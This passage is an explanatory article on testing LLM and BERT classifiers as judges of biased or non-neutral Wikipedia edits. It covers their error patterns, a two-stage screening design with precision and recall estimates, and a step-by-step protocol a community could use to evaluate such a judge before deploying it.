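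An LLM applies the same leaning to every article, whereas an editor with unusual standards affects only the articles that editor works on, where others can object. If Wikipedia had relied on the strictest or the most lenient of the LLMs that Vlahos and colleagues tested, most of the errors would have been in the same direction in every article.

The leaning can also change with a new model version, as GPT-4o's did in the Reddit test. To people whose posts the model judged, it would have looked as if the moderators had relaxed the rules.

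Errors also seem to be more common in specialist text. Ahamed and colleagues had too few medical sentences to rely on, but combining them with the scientific, technical and business sentences gives a more useful sample of 50. Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the label on 25 of those, compared with 99 of the other 350 sentences (28 percent). Including the nine legal sentences would lower the specialist rate only to about 47 percent. Picking these groups after seeing that they had the highest rates exaggerates the gap. When Ahamed and colleagues sorted sentences by topic instead of vocabulary, science had the highest accuracy of four topics, but on only eight sentences. A judge with this weakness would do the most damage in articles where few other editors know enough to notice its errors.

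Finally, an LLM can give a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict. GPT-4 flagged a properly attributed statement as "an opinion stated as a fact", which would have been a good reason to flag a different sentence. A newcomer might well believe the explanation and delete the statement.

There is still a good case for using LLMs where people make the decisions. LLMs need no training labels and adapt quickly to new rules, and they can also explain a flag, so the author can respond to it. BERT gives only a score, so the author has to guess which word caused the problem. If an LLM flags "hypocrite", the author can reply that the sentence attributes the word to an advertisement, and a person who reads the exchange can see whether the flag was correct.

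A Foundation engineer has tested this idea with a prompt asking an LLM to compare the text before and after an edit and name the policies the edit may break, with links. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate how approach Santhosh proposed could enable us to detect presence/absence* lists what the trial left out. The engineer had prepared the texts by hand as plain text, so the LLM couldn't have detected, for example, a harmless-looking phrase that linked to an outside website. Real edits can also change tables and templates, or several distant parts of a long article. The team wondered whether the prompt could help measure the effects of Tone Check, where an LLM's mistakes wouldn't reach any author directly.

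### A small model first, then an LLM

A small model can score every edit and pass only the ones it flags to an LLM. With BERT's rates and the 5 percent base rate, the LLM would process about 1,680 of 10,000 edits, which cuts its running cost by 83 percent.

Letting the LLM overrule the small model may also improve precision. If the LLM is Sonnet 4.5 and its mistakes are independent of BERT's, 136 of BERT's 200 correct flags would remain, along with about 446 of its 1,480 false ones. Precision would roughly double, to 23 percent, but recall would fall from 40 to 27 percent. The actual gain in precision would probably be smaller, because both kinds of model tend to react to loaded words and so make some of the same mistakes.

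If the LLM can only explain flags, not reject them, precision stays at 12 percent. The LLM would also have to explain what is wrong with 1,480 wrongly flagged edits, and it would probably invent problems. The prompt should therefore ask whether the passage breaks the rule, rather than why, and allow "no" as an answer.

None of the studies described so far has tested this arrangement on Wikipedia. The rewriting experiment is somewhat encouraging, because GPT-4 was much better at finding the words that editors objected to than at deciding whether a passage was biased. An LLM may therefore help authors more by pointing to specific words than by judging whether a passage is biased.

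### Testing a judge before using it

A community that is considering an editorial judge could test it in these steps.

1. Collect local labels. At least three experienced editors should judge recent edits without seeing the model's verdict or one another's. How often they disagree shows how much any judge could achieve.

2. Estimate the base rate from a random sample. If 5 percent of edits are biased, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 biased ones. That fixes the base rate to within about 1.4 percentage points but leaves a margin of up to 14 points on recall. To measure precision, the editors should also label about 300 flagged edits. Missed violations take more work. With Sonnet's rates, only about 23 of every 1,000 unflagged edits would be biased.

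3. Set the threshold for a particular use, with a limit on false flags that the community has agreed in advance. A judge that is good enough to prompt authors needs a new test before anyone lets it hide or revert their edits.

4. Compare errors by topic, using topics chosen before anyone sees the results. With 100 sound edits on a topic and a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent, the margin of error is still about nine points. Twenty edits would show only the most extreme problems.

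5. Run the same edits twice. Ahamed and colleagues left their LLMs at the default temperature, a setting that usually allows some randomness, so a second run could have given different verdicts. The share of verdicts that change between identical runs is the background level against which to judge a new prompt or model version. After each such change, the community should repeat the test and count how many verdicts moved in each direction.

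6. Let the judge run silently for a few weeks, recording flags without showing them. Then show them to a random half of users, with written rules for when to stop. The rules should include numbers for reverts and abandoned edits.

7. Give authors a way to appeal to a person. Asking the same LLM to reconsider would bring the same leaning to the case. Editors should also review a random sample of the flags that nobody appeals, because a newcomer who receives an unfair one may simply leave.
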